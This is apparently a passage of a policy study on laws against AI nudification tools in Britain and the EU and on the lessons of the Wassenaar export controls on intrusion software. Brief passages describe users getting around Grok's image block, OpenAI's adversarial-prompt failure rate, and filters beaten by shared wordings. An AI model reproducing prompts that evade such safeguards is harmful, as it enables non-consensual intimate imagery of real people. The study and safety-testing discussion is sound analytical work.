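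The objection about surveillance is harder to answer, because a provider cannot detect abuse without inspecting what people do with the tool. Solaiman and colleagues list surveillance among the concerns about APIs, and with image editors the provider would be looking at family photographs and sometimes at pictures of the user's own body. Age and identity checks collect still more personal information. Running a model at home avoids this. Shevlane proposes monitoring that preserves privacy, and an automatic check that deletes the picture straight afterwards would address much of the concern where the harm is visible in the picture. But deleting the records would prevent the provider from looking for patterns across requests.

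A provider may also earn money from the misuse it is supposed to police. Even an honest company feels some of this pressure. Solaiman and colleagues point out that refusals and mistaken blocks put customers off, and that competition rewards wider access with less friction. Seger and colleagues add that a developer who pauses between stages can lose its market to one who doesn't, unless regulation binds both. Supporters of hosting can point to Meta, which dropped the @-mention within three days, though only after a public outcry. The woman in the beach picture may not know it exists, and she has no union to complain for her.

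Seger and colleagues therefore want governments to back the controls with mandatory audits, liability, licences and fines. This pressure might be enough to make the owner of a general image editor comply, because they have plenty of other customers to protect. The owner of an app that only undresses people would have to close the whole business to comply, and is unlikely to do so unless someone can order it.

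## The case for refusing or banning the function

In 2026 legislators in Britain and the European Union agreed on laws against apps of this kind. The British law grew out of a proposal by Baroness Bertin, a Conservative member of the House of Lords who had led an independent review of pornography. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* quotes Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's negotiators, as saying that a ban was a key part of Parliament's position in negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

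Supporters of a ban first argue that the function harms people who never used it, such as the colleague in the beach photograph or a girl whose classmate runs her school photograph through a nudification app. Neither accepted any terms of service or got anything in return. Warnings, age limits and the freedom to switch providers protect customers, but the customer of a nudification app gets what he wanted, and the person harmed is someone else. A provider gains no sale by protecting that person and may lose one.

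Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer who campaigns on intimate images, thinks the wrong is done as soon as the picture exists. In a speech reported in Church Times' *Women live under threat that anyone can own explicit images of them* (2024), she called making a woman's naked image without her consent "an act of abuse". Some people are harmed before any picture of them exists. Some girls told Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, during research for her report *One day this could happen to me* (2025), that they would rather stay off the internet entirely than risk becoming the subject of a fake nude.

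Removing a picture later does not undo the harm. In a debate on 2 March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026), Owen said that the Revenge Porn Helpline, a British service for victims, gets about 90% of reported material taken down, and that the rest is on sites that do not comply. She quoted one victim, Jane, who described "reporting the same material, and watching it reappear". Another, Daria, said that her abuser still had the images after his conviction. The journalist Shanti Das examined 98 image-abuse offences prosecuted in magistrates' courts in England and Wales over six months. Only three led to an order depriving the offender of property such as a phone. These examples concern intimate images in general, but an abuser can keep a fake as easily as a real photograph.

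### How sound the numbers are

The best recent survey covers children. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) reports that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes within the past year. The total is an estimate scaled up from nationally representative household surveys that UNICEF ran with the polling company Ipsos, which included children aged 12 to 17 and their parents or caregivers. It is probably too low if many children never learned of a picture or did not want to mention it, though some may also have reported a rumour. The rate was 1 in 25 in some of the countries, but Global Issues' *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (2026) presented this as the rate for all the children.

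In Britain, the online-safety charity Internet Matters (2024) found that 13% of teenagers had had an "experience" with a nude deepfake. This included coming across one online or knowing someone who had used a nudifying app, so the figure measures how familiar teenagers are with these images, not how many are victims. Boys reported such experiences twice as often as girls (18% against 9%), although the charity says girls are more likely to be victims.

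Several percentages in the political debate are older or narrower than they sound. The Children's Commissioner writes in the foreword to her report that 99% of sexually explicit deepfakes online show women and girls. *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual 'nudifier apps'* says instead that women and girls are 99% of all deepfake victims. Neither gives a source, but the number matches a 2023 study of deepfake pornography videos, conducted by the cybersecurity company Security Hero. Most of the people in those videos were entertainers. The study is decent evidence about public pornography sites and weaker evidence about pictures that circulate in one school, though the Commissioner adds that many of the tools work only on female bodies.

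Heinz and Batista Cabanas also write that people made as many as 96% of nudified images without the subject's knowledge. The figure seems to come from Deeptrace, a company that found 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019 and classed 96% of them as non-consensual pornography. Deeptrace measured how many deepfake videos were pornographic, years before today's image generators, so its count cannot show how often users of a nudification app have the subject's permission. One would need to know that to judge how many harmless uses a ban would end.

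Peers often cited a 380% rise in AI-generated child abuse imagery between 2023 and 2024. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such imagery and gets it removed, confirmed 51 reports containing it in 2023 and 245 in 2024. The rise is real, but it starts from a low number, and a single report can cover many images. In their article, Heinz and Batista Cabanas cite a 26,385% increase, which matches the foundation's count of AI-generated abuse videos, up from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. They blame nudification tools, but the count does not show which tools people used to make the videos.

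Evidence on how the pictures affect people is thinner. Teenagers told Internet Matters that a deepfake might be a greater violation than a real image because they have no control over it. Heinz and Batista Cabanas mention a study in which people who had faced threats to post explicit images of them had higher odds of self-harm and suicide attempts. This link does not show how much of the distress the threats caused, and the threats need not involve fakes. Individual cases do show fakes being used for such threats. In a debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a peer described a 16-year-old boy who contacted the charity Childline because someone had made fake sexual images of him and wanted £200 not to share them.

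### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Supporters of a ban make a similar argument about fake intimate images. The woman in the picture could protect herself only by keeping every photograph of her face off the internet, and even then somebody could take a new one. The police have to find abusers one at a time. The abuser could avoid the harm by leaving her alone, but he is the person who wants the picture. The supplier can refuse the function to everyone with one decision. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, overstated the difficulty of enforcement when he told Heinz and Batista Cabanas that "we cannot enforce human behaviour here", since courts have convicted abusers. But James Strahler's case shows how long enforcement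 can take.

Baroness Bertin wanted the law to cover users as well. Her amendment, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, would have made it an offence to possess software whose primary purpose is to create such images. Baroness Levitt, the justice minister, replied that people often use these tools through a website or chatbot, without possessing any software. A possession offence might therefore cover a downloaded program but not the same program on a website, whereas a rule for suppliers covers both.

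Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, argued against excusing careless suppliers, saying that a company that accidentally poisons children's food does not "get a free pass". Levitt answered that the criminal law very rarely punishes accidents and that regulation may handle them better. Yet the Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Sixth Supplementary ECHR memorandum*, which assesses the ban against the European Convention on Human Rights, classes the new offence as strict liability. Prosecutors must show that a reasonable person would think the supplier provided the tool for making intimate images, but they need not prove that the supplier meant anyone harm.

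Abuse is easiest to stop at the supplier only if the law can reach the supplier. When Bertin objected that the nudification ban would not extend beyond British apps, Levitt conceded that criminal offences usually require British jurisdiction, although this offence also covers British nationals and companies acting abroad. Bertin had warned earlier that announcing a ban as "done" could give victims false hope, according to Parallel Parliament's *Baroness Bertin debates involving the Ministry of Justice during the 2024 Parliament*.

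### Banning a product, a feature or a model

Refusing to offer a function also takes something away from the supplier's harmless users, and how much they lose depends on what is removed. A government can ban a product that only undresses people in images, make the owner of a general image editor remove that feature, or keep a whole image model off the market.

The case for removing a function depends on what share of its uses are abusive. As an invented example, assume that removal stops half the abuse and the other half moves elsewhere. If 900 of every 1,000 uses of an undressing app are abusive, closing it prevents 450 abusive pictures and loses 100 harmless ones. This is worthwhile even if an abusive picture does only a quarter as much harm as a harmless one does good. If half the requests to undress someone in a general editor are abusive, removing the feature prevents 250 abusive pictures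 and loses 500 harmless ones per 1,000 requests, so an abusive picture must do more than twice as much harm as a harmless one does good. If only one in 1,000 uses of a whole model is abusive, withdrawing the model is worthwhile only if the harm is about 2,000 times the good.

Many people would say that the harm of a fake nude of a schoolgirl outweighs the benefit of 2,000 birthday cards. Some would refuse to weigh one against the other at all. Lagodinsky said that dignity "should always be on the winning side". Taken literally, this principle would rule out every capable image model, because someone could use any of them to humiliate another person.

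The leading supporters of bans want safeguards for other AI tools rather than a ban on them all. The Children's Commissioner wants the government to ban nudification tools outright because "there is no good reason for their existence", but she wants other AI services to meet the same standards as any online platform. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), she proposed that companies developing generative AI should have a legal duty to screen their tools for nudification risks to children and reduce those risks. UNICEF also asks developers for robust safeguards against misuse.

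A ban that covered only dedicated apps would be easy to evade. SWGfL, the charity that runs the Revenge Porn Helpline, feared that suppliers could escape a ban on tools "designed exclusively" for nudification by claiming that undressing people was not their main feature. The Scottish Government's *Protections in the justice system for women and girls* proposes covering tools designed "solely or principally" to make intimate images, which leaves suppliers some room to make the same argument. Levitt said that the British offence applies whether or not making such images is the tool's primary purpose.

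General products can also do more damage than the specialist apps. Heinz and Batista Cabanas report that Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour in early January 2026. The figure comes from a researcher's 24-hour count, which included pictures that were merely suggestive. X then roughly did what removing a feature would involve. It blocked pictures of real people in revealing clothing in some countries and kept the rest of the image generator, but users still found ways around the block.

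Parliament has banned AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material, according to a government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Such a model has no harmless use, so the case for banning it is as strong as the case against an undressing app. Kidron complained that the government had narrowed an earlier proposal to cover only files made deliberately and exclusively for this purpose. Lord Russell, who supported her, called those files "the tip of the iceberg". Kidron's own amendment would have left general models available but required their providers to assess the risk of child abuse imagery and act on it within 14 days.

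The beach picture is the hardest case for those who favor refusal or a ban, because there is no specialist app or separate feature to ban. A provider would have to stop users from combining any two people in one image, even for a family joke.

### Consenting adults and safety testers

When ministers announced the British ban in *Protecting young people online at the heart of new VAWG strategy*, they described tools that make fake nudes of real people "without their permission". The clause they later wrote is wider. Hanson and Levitt (2026) explain in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that it covers all intimate image generators, whether or not the images are consensual. The two ministers say the ban should target those who design and supply the tools and "profit from the profound distress and victimisation of others".

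That explains why the government chose suppliers over users, but not why the law covers consensual images. A better reason for covering them is that a tool cannot verify consent. If the law exempted consensual images, the owner of any undressing app could add a consent checkbox and keep operating as before.

The offence, like Minnesota's ban, is open to the objection that it takes away harmless uses. Adults may want to undress pictures of themselves, artists may want to do the same with willing models, and surgeons may want to show patients how their breasts could look after reconstruction. The Home Office and Ministry of Justice acknowledge that the offence may affect suppliers of these generators and people's access to them. They consider it proportionate because a supplier has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use.

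A service that checked the user's face against the photograph might therefore still be allowed, which would help someone editing a picture of herself. The artist would need the model to take part in the check too. But the supplier has to prove that its steps were reasonable, and a small developer may find it safer to drop the function. Supporters of the ban can reply that the loss is small, because an adult who wants a nude picture of himself can use a camera. This is a fair answer to most of the objectors, but not to the surgeon, who cannot photograph the result of an operation before operating.

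To find out whether a model will produce illegal images, safety testers have to try to make it do so, and succeeding may be a crime. The British government has responded with a legal defence for selected experts who test models for child abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and extreme pornography, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2026). Kidron welcomed the defence but pointed out that it allows companies to test their models but doesn't require them to. It also covers only people a minister has authorised, so an independent researcher who distrusts a company's results needs government approval before relying on the defence.

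## Export controls on intrusion software and the problem of definition

Computer-security researchers had a similar dispute with the American government in 2015, when it proposed to make them get a licence before sharing certain tools and findings with foreigners. The government wanted to stop companies selling spyware to repressive regimes. But the proposed rule defined spyware by what it does, and much of the software that protects computers does the same things.

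### Why governments wanted to license spyware

After the Arab Spring of 2011, news reports indicated that Western companies had supplied surveillance technology to governments accused of serious human-rights abuses. *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), by the British campaign group Privacy International, describes two cases. In one, FinFisher, a program that infects a computer and spies on its user, was allegedly used against 77 computers in Bahrain, including those of prominent human-rights lawyers, activists and politicians. In the other, investigators were looking into Amesys, whose internet-monitoring system, Eagle, had gone to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya.

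France and Britain took the problem to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods that they will require a licence to export. It had 41 members in 2013, including the United States, Russia and most of the European Union, and now has 42. Any member can propose a change to the lists, but all members must accept it. The Arrangement is not a treaty, so each state writes the controls into its own law and decides which exports to allow. In December 2013 the members added internet-monitoring systems, which France had backed, and tools connected with *intrusion software* such as FinFisher, which Britain had backed.

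Punishment is rarely practical when the abuser is a government. A lawyer who finds spyware on her computer cannot expect much help from the police if they bought it. But the supplier may be in Italy or Germany, where officials can stop the sale.

Licensing gives the government a record of a secretive trade, according to *Export Controls and Spyware*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (Bromley and Maletta, 2025), because an exporter has to name the product, the buyer, the end user and the intended use. Officials can refuse the sale or restrict who may use the product and how, and they can prosecute a company that sells without permission. There are also few suppliers to watch, since only 43 of the 188 surveillance companies the study identified make spyware. Bromley and Maletta prefer to call the listed tools "single-use", because companies design them solely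 for police and intelligence agencies.

Privacy International supported licensing for these reasons, but it did not want governments to license security research. It had campaigned against export restrictions on encryption in the 1990s. It also thought that controlling every *exploit*, a piece of code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, made no sense, because researchers write exploits to test whether systems are secure. Its position depended on a definition that would cover FinFisher but not security research.

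### The definition, clause by clause

A program must meet two conditions to count as intrusion software. First, it must be "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as the barriers that keep one program from interfering with another. Second, it must take or modify data, or change a program's "standard execution path", the sequence of steps the program normally follows, so that it carries out instructions from outside.

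FinFisher fits this description well, but so do many useful programs, at least in part.

| Condition | What spyware does | What useful software does |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids monitoring tools | Hides from the security software on a phone | A testing tool slips past a company's alarms to find out whether they work |
| Defeats protections | Breaks into the phone | A rescue tool breaks into ransomware that has locked somebody's files |
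| Takes or modifies data | Copies messages and passwords | The rescue tool extracts the key to the files; an automatic updater replaces old system files |
| Makes a program run outside instructions | Lets the spy control the phone | A debugger lets a programmer pause a program and alter it; a researcher makes a faulty program open the calculator |

The calculator example comes from a letter that Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, wrote to the American government. A researcher who finds a flaw usually proves it with a *proof-of-concept exploit*, which makes the faulty program do something harmless that its developers never intended. On Windows, the exploit traditionally opens the calculator. Bratus pointed out that opening the calculator is not on the program's standard path and that the instructions come from outside, so the demonstration meets the last condition in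 the table. It often also meets one of the first two, because software makers give low priority to flaws that existing protections already block.

The Wassenaar members foresaw some of these difficulties. A note to the definition excludes debuggers and other reverse-engineering tools, along with programs that enforce copyright restrictions. The note helps the makers of those products, but the definition was too broad, and the note does not list every kind of software that should be exempt.

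The definition also left out some harmful software. American officials said, in answers Bratus quotes, that their rule would not control technology for making malware that only damages or destroys systems. A researcher's demonstration that opened a calculator was therefore closer to meeting the definition than a program written to wreck a power station.

None of the conditions is about permission. A bank may hire specialists to break into its own network, which is called penetration testing. They may use the same methods as a secret police force that breaks into a journalist's laptop, but the bank has agreed to the break-in. *Principles for state approaches to commercial cyber intrusion capabilities* (Shires, 2024), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, treats permission as the main distinction and divides cyber intrusion into "permissioned" and "unpermissioned".

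### Controlling the equipment around the spyware

Wassenaar's members did not put intrusion software itself on the list. A presentation by the Wassenaar Arrangement gives two reasons: each specimen is different, and any infected device could become an export violation. Somebody who flew abroad with an infected laptop might have broken the law without knowing it. British officials told Privacy International that they also wanted researchers to be able to send each other samples of malware.

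The members instead listed systems, equipment and software for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software. FinFisher's customers could infect a target through a USB stick, a fake website or a false software update, and the drafters wanted to control the equipment that made this possible. They also listed "technology" for developing intrusion software, which in export law means the information needed to make it.

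This protected people who exchange malware samples but created trouble for people who make security products. Bratus's first example was the *sandbox*, a sealed environment in which an antivirus company runs captured malware to see what it does. A sandbox has to communicate with the malware, so it fits the control's wording. So do programs that find flaws by automatically generating exploits for them. Metasploit, a free tool that penetration testers use, also generates exploits. Bratus thought the control would also have covered training courses in which students attack deliberately weak software.

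The members did better with internet-monitoring systems. That control covers only products that perform every function on a list, which includes analysing internet traffic, searching it for a particular person's details and mapping that person's relationships. American officials expected only five or six products to qualify, and the control drew far fewer complaints. A paper published by Access Now, a digital-rights group, noted that the intrusion-software control was more broadly defined. A control can therefore define a harmful tool by what it does, if few harmless products do the same combination of things. Breaking into a computer does not distinguish harmful tools in this way, because defenders have to do it too.

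### The American proposal of 2015

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed the rule in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) on 20 May 2015. BIS is the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of dual-use goods. Companies would have needed a licence to send the listed items to any country except Canada, with hardly any exceptions. BIS wrote that the controls covered penetration-testing products and "proprietary research" on computer vulnerabilities, neither of which is named in the Wassenaar text. It also planned to refuse most licences for items with "rootkit" or "zero-day exploit" capabilities. A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a computer, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker has not yet had a chance to fix.

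BIS does not seem to have expected much opposition. According to Privacy International, its first review had found only a handful of products that the spyware entry would cover. But by the end of the 60-day comment period it had received more than 260 comments, "virtually all of them negative", a Commerce official told Congress (quoted in Hall, 2016, *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*). BIS later put the total at almost 300. More than a hundred members of Congress also asked the president's national security adviser to intervene.

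BIS sorted the objections into three groups. Many people complained that the rule covered far more than its drafters intended, for the reasons Bratus gave. Others objected to the burden of getting licences for ordinary security work. Iain Mulholland of the software company VMware told Roll Call, in *Proposed Tech-Export Rules Bashed by Companies, Researchers*, that many researchers work alone or in pairs and would stop sharing their findings rather than apply. A licence could take months, during which attackers could use the flaw a researcher had found.

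The third objection was that the control on technology could cripple research. BIS replied that researchers could freely share information about how to find a flaw and what caused it, but would need a licence to share information on turning it into a reliable exploit. Bratus thought the licence requirement would cover the most useful findings, because software makers most want to know which flaws attackers can reliably exploit. He added that understanding a new flaw in detail enables someone to exploit it, so the two kinds of information are hard to separate.

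The rule exempted published research, but companies often let researchers examine their products only if the researchers promise to keep the results confidential. Bratus could not have studied equipment for electricity grids without such a promise. He also worked with foreign graduate students. American law treats giving controlled information to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so he might have needed a licence to discuss his research with them.

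Privacy International thought some of the alarm was unjustified. BIS officials had assured the group that they did not intend to restrict exploit research or even the sale of exploits, and that nobody would need a licence to report a flaw. But the group agreed that the proposal lacked clear protections for such work. Officials' assurances give researchers little protection if a later official can read the published rule differently.

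EFF (2015) said that researchers write proofs of concept with the same tools that others use to develop zero-day exploits for sale, and that the only difference between the two products is a price tag. This is the strongest point in the researchers' case because it applies to any definition based on function, however carefully drafted.

### The narrower British reading

Britain had been applying the same Wassenaar text since the start of 2015 without comparable protest. Its officials told Privacy International that nobody needed a licence to research vulnerabilities, report a flaw or sell software that unlocks an iPhone. They also excluded fuzzers, which look for flaws by feeding a program unexpected input. A zero-day exploit did not need a licence merely because somebody could use it in spyware.

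British officials did not exempt every exploit, though. SIPRI's *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026) cites British guidance of August 2015 as an indication that the controls can cover transfers of vulnerabilities and exploits. Vupen, a company that sold exploits to governments, maintained that the new rules covered all exploits. Researchers in Britain therefore depended on the licensing office to interpret the controls sensibly. That worked reasonably well, but it protected them less than an exemption in the text would have.

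### How negotiators repaired the rule

On 1 March 2016 Penny Pritzker, the US commerce secretary, announced that the government would not adopt the proposed controls and would instead ask the other Wassenaar members to delete the entry on technology for developing intrusion software. The members kept the entry, but in December 2017 they published three changes, which BIS describes in the Federal Register (2021).

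The first change substituted "command and control" for "operation" and "communication with". The new phrase describes the console a spy uses to direct an infected phone better than it describes the sandbox an antivirus company uses to watch malware. The second change kept the entry on technology but excluded information that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The third excluded products that only provide basic software updates, which removed a concern for the makers of automatic updaters.

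The second change, an exception for vulnerability disclosure, helped researchers most. It depends on why the information is shared and with whom, rather than on what the information can do. Vulnerability disclosure means identifying a flaw, or reporting it to or analysing it with the people responsible for fixing it, in order to get it fixed. A researcher can therefore send a detailed description of a flaw to the software's maker without a licence, but may need one to send the same description to a spyware company. The members made no similar exception for penetration-testing tools, and according to Bromley and Maletta, some governments still apply the controls to advanced versions of these tools.

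BIS adopted the revised text in an interim rule of October 2021, which took effect on 7 March 2022 after a delay (Mohawk Global, 2022). The rule added an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies send the listed items to most countries without a licence. The exception does not apply to a few countries under the strictest American controls. Exports to government customers in a longer list of countries usually need a licence, as do exports to private customers in some of them. The rules are looser for banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies, and for anyone who needs the item to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack.

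An exporter also cannot use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without authorization from the system's owner, operator or administrator. The 2013 definition had not mentioned authorization, and BIS added this condition in 2021.

BIS estimated that the rule would lead to 170 additional licence applications a year. At 29.6 minutes each and $30 an hour, the paperwork would cost $2,520. That covers only the time spent on the form, not lawyers' fees or delays. BIS had no export data for the new intrusion-software entries, so it extrapolated from general trade figures. It expected about 1,010 shipments a year under those entries to qualify for the exception and 50 to need a licence. But the law firm DLA Piper warned in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) that the exception was so "highly fact-specific" that it would help with only a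 narrow subset of exports. Because the exception depends on the customer rather than on what the software does, an exporter has to find out who the customer is, where it is and what it wants before it can know whether it needs a licence.

### Effects on sales and research

It is hard to tell how much spyware the controls have kept off the market. Italy implemented them partly to stop Hacking Team, a company in Milan, from selling to repressive governments. Hacking Team said in 2015 that it was complying, but Eva Galperin of EFF told Roll Call that the rules "never slowed them down", citing internal documents that showed the company still selling freely. One company's behaviour soon after the rules took effect is limited evidence, but it shows that a licence requirement achieves little if officials grant the licences or fail to enforce it.

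Between 2015 and 2022, EU countries reported between 7 and 25 licence applications and approvals a year for intrusion software. Bromley and Maletta caution that these numbers mean little unless readers know which products they cover. Only 14 member states supplied data on surveillance exports for 2022.

Using trade data, Human Rights Watch reported in May 2026 that at least six EU countries had sold surveillance technology to more than two dozen countries with documented records of human-rights violations (The Star, *Europe exports spyware to human rights abusers, watchdog says*, 2026). The exports included intrusion software and telephone interception systems, and the destinations included Azerbaijan and Rwanda, according to BCSDN, a network of civil-society groups in the Balkans. Human Rights Watch objected that governments had licensed such exports. A better definition would not have prevented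 those sales, because officials already had the power to refuse them.

Outsiders also struggle to check what officials approve. The European Commission tells member states to report the types of technology and the destinations separately, so the reports don't show which product went where. According to Quartz (2026), the Commission says so few companies export these items that combined figures might reveal commercial secrets. The small number of suppliers does make the trade easier to license.

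The EU has also tried a rule based on purpose. Since 2021, its member states have been able to require an export licence for unlisted surveillance products that may be intended for repression or serious violations of human rights. Bromley and Brockmann found no report of any government or company having used this power by March 2026. One likely reason is that somebody has to know about the intended repression and report it. The exporter is best placed to know, but it loses a sale by telling the authorities.

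SIPRI has nevertheless called export controls the most effective policy response so far to the misuse of surveillance tools, while acknowledging gaps and inconsistencies. That is a comparison with other policies, many of which were weak. Bromley and Maletta argue more modestly that the controls create records, allow refusals and make prosecution possible. The controls clearly do these things, but it is unknown whether there is less spyware as a result.

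The evidence on how the rules affect research is no better. The most alarming predictions were about the American proposal of 2015, which never took effect, so they are not evidence of what the later, narrower rules have done. However, companies told Bromley and Brockmann that they were unsure whether the rules covered ordinary work, such as writing an exploit to test a client's defences with no plan to report the flaw to the software's maker. The British guidance of 2015 remains the only national guidance specifically on the scope of these entries. A company that exports exploits said that direct contact with its licensing office had resolved its questions, but a researcher working alone may not have that access.

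### Spyware policy in 2026

Some critics of the 2015 proposal wanted governments to stop defining tools altogether. "Rather than define tools, define the buyers", said Joseph Lorenzo Hall of CDT. The United States did something similar in November 2021, though it named sellers. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) reports that two Israeli spyware companies became subject to a "presumption of denial", meaning BIS will normally refuse permission to export American technology to them. Officials can do this without distinguishing a sandbox from a spy's console, but they need to know who is behind a sale. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) describes the secrecy of brokers and resellers as a gap in current policy.

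Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have found it harder to agree on new controls since Russia, a member, invaded Ukraine in 2022. Much of the discussion has moved to the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France started in 2024. Under its "voluntary and non-binding" code of practice, adopted in April 2025, governments commit to using export controls and considering human rights when licensing spyware. By March 2026, 27 states had endorsed the code, including the United States and Italy. India and Israel, where 16 of the 43 spyware makers that Bromley and Maletta identified are located, had not.

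Guidelines for the companies followed in November 2026. They recommend that suppliers comply with export controls, assess risks and keep checking who can use their products. The United States signed on, but these guidelines are voluntary too (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*). Access Now had wanted suppliers to be required to build in "kill switches" that would let them disable spyware after a sale. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told Starks that there is no clear way to track what governments do to carry out their commitments. *Tackling Spyware Abuse* (Amirfar, 2026) calls for binding and enforceable rules, as several human-rights groups have done.

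Governments also disagree about spyware that runs on the supplier's servers. If a customer abroad uses the software through a website without downloading it, some states may not regard this as an export. Bromley and Brockmann report that the EU is working on common guidance.

### What carries over to generative tools

The main lesson for image editors and voice cloners is that a tool's purpose is hard to infer from its function. Negotiators made the spyware rule workable by adding exemptions for particular users and uses. Lawmakers who regulate image tools have to decide how far to rely on similar exemptions.

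The internet-monitoring control suggests that a narrow definition may be possible for some tools. An app that only undresses people in photos is a specialised product that a lawmaker can describe without including much else. General image editors are more like Metasploit, because their harmless users need the same functions as abusers do.

Permission is harder to establish for pictures than for computers. A penetration tester normally works for the owner of the network, who can sign a contract saying what the tester may attack, and an exporter can ask to see that contract. BIS could make authorization a condition because people doing legitimate security work usually have some evidence of it. The provider of an image editor has no such contract to inspect.

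The exemption for published software makes sense in computer security, where publication helps defenders learn about a flaw, but copying it for generative tools would be a mistake. The developer of a voice cloner could avoid the controls by publishing the weights, which nobody could then recall. The uncertainty about hosted spyware would leave a gap for tools that are never published, since a rule that applied only when software crossed a border might miss a foreign nudification website.

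Licensing also depends on having few suppliers and customers. A spyware company may sell to a few dozen governments, whose human-rights records are public, and an official can spend weeks reviewing one sale. BIS expected 170 more applications a year from its whole rule, whereas an image editor can have millions of users.

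## The 2026 laws against nudification tools

The European Union and Britain wrote rules that define undressing apps by their purpose. Legislators had reason to avoid defining them by what they do, because an image editor removes a coat in much the same way as it changes the coat's colour. The Wassenaar Arrangement's negotiators had defined intrusion software by what it does, and then needed years to add the exemptions that made the definition workable.

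A *purpose test* depends on what someone made or supplied a tool for. A *foreseeability test* depends on whether the supplier could expect misuse and had adequate safeguards against it. The EU combines the two. Britain relies on purpose, judged objectively, and gives careful suppliers a defence. Both laws followed the mass generation of sexualised images with Grok. A ban on specialist apps alone would not have covered Grok, the best-known case, because it is a general chatbot.

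### The European rule

The EU's ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It is part of the AI Act, whose Article 5 lists practices that are illegal throughout the Union. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the wording that legislators added.

Point (ba) of Article 5(1) covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and given for that particular piece of material. Because the rule includes audio, it covers a cloned voice that makes someone seem to be having sex. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. Its only exception is for people with a defence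 under national law, who might include the police.

Almost any capable image generator will occasionally produce a picture that fits point (ba), so that point alone could put the suppliers of all of them in breach. Paragraph 1a limits its reach. A supplier breaks the rule if the system's intended purpose is to make such material. Under the Act, the intended purpose is determined by the provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents. An advertisement promising to undress any woman in a photograph would be enough to establish that purpose.

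A supplier can also break the rule without advertising such a use. This happens if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or features, users can get it without "significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the outcome, take account of foreseeable misuse, and correct misuse that the provider observes or hears about.

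Under the foreseeability test, a consent checkbox doesn't protect the owner of an undressing app, because anyone can predict that some customers will tick it dishonestly. Without that test, the owner could point to the checkbox and argue that non-consensual images are not the app's purpose. An app that confirmed consent with the person in the picture would have a much better case.

Paragraph 1a has a separate rule for a *deployer*, the Act's word for an organisation or professional that uses an AI system. Deployers break the law only if they use the system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. An advertising agency that asks for a swimwear picture and unexpectedly gets a nude does not break this rule. Article 5 has no exception for satire, so a studio that sets out to make a realistic nude of a politician breaks the rule even if the film is satirical. The makers of *South Park*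 might have had trouble under this rule if they had used an AI system in Europe to produce their naked Donald Trump.

Under the AI Act, someone who uses a tool at home for private reasons is not a deployer. The Act therefore leaves a man who uses one to make a fake nude of a colleague for his own amusement to national criminal law.

Ordinary retouching is safe under paragraph 1b, because the rule does not apply to an edit that leaves intimate parts no more exposed than before and does not change the nature of any sexual activity. As far as this rule is concerned, a photographer can brighten a nude portrait without asking the subject for consent again.

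According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% figure is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million.

### How good the safeguards have to be

Whether a general image editor is legal in the EU depends on the vague phrase "reasonable and adequate". Article 5 sets no maximum failure rate and lists no required measures. A provider will say that "reasonable" leaves room for some failures, while a victim's lawyer will point out that the safeguards must "reliably prevent" the images.

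OpenAI's test results show how much those readings differ. In the tests, 0.52% of hostile prompts got a forbidden sexual picture past the company's checks. That may be a reasonable rate, but a million such prompts would still produce about 5,200 pictures.

A low average failure rate can also hide a serious weakness. A filter might stop 995 of 1,000 differently worded requests to undress someone, but the five wordings that get through may work every time, and users will share them. The outcome is then reproducible in the ordinary sense of the word, even though the filter fails on only 0.5% of test requests. How quickly the provider blocks a wording after learning about it may therefore matter more than the average, which would explain why the text includes a duty to correct misuse.

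The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect, with comments open until 8 January 2027. Companies therefore had to obey the ban for at least five weeks before the Commission could finalize the guidelines. The final version should help, but judges will decide how to interpret the law.

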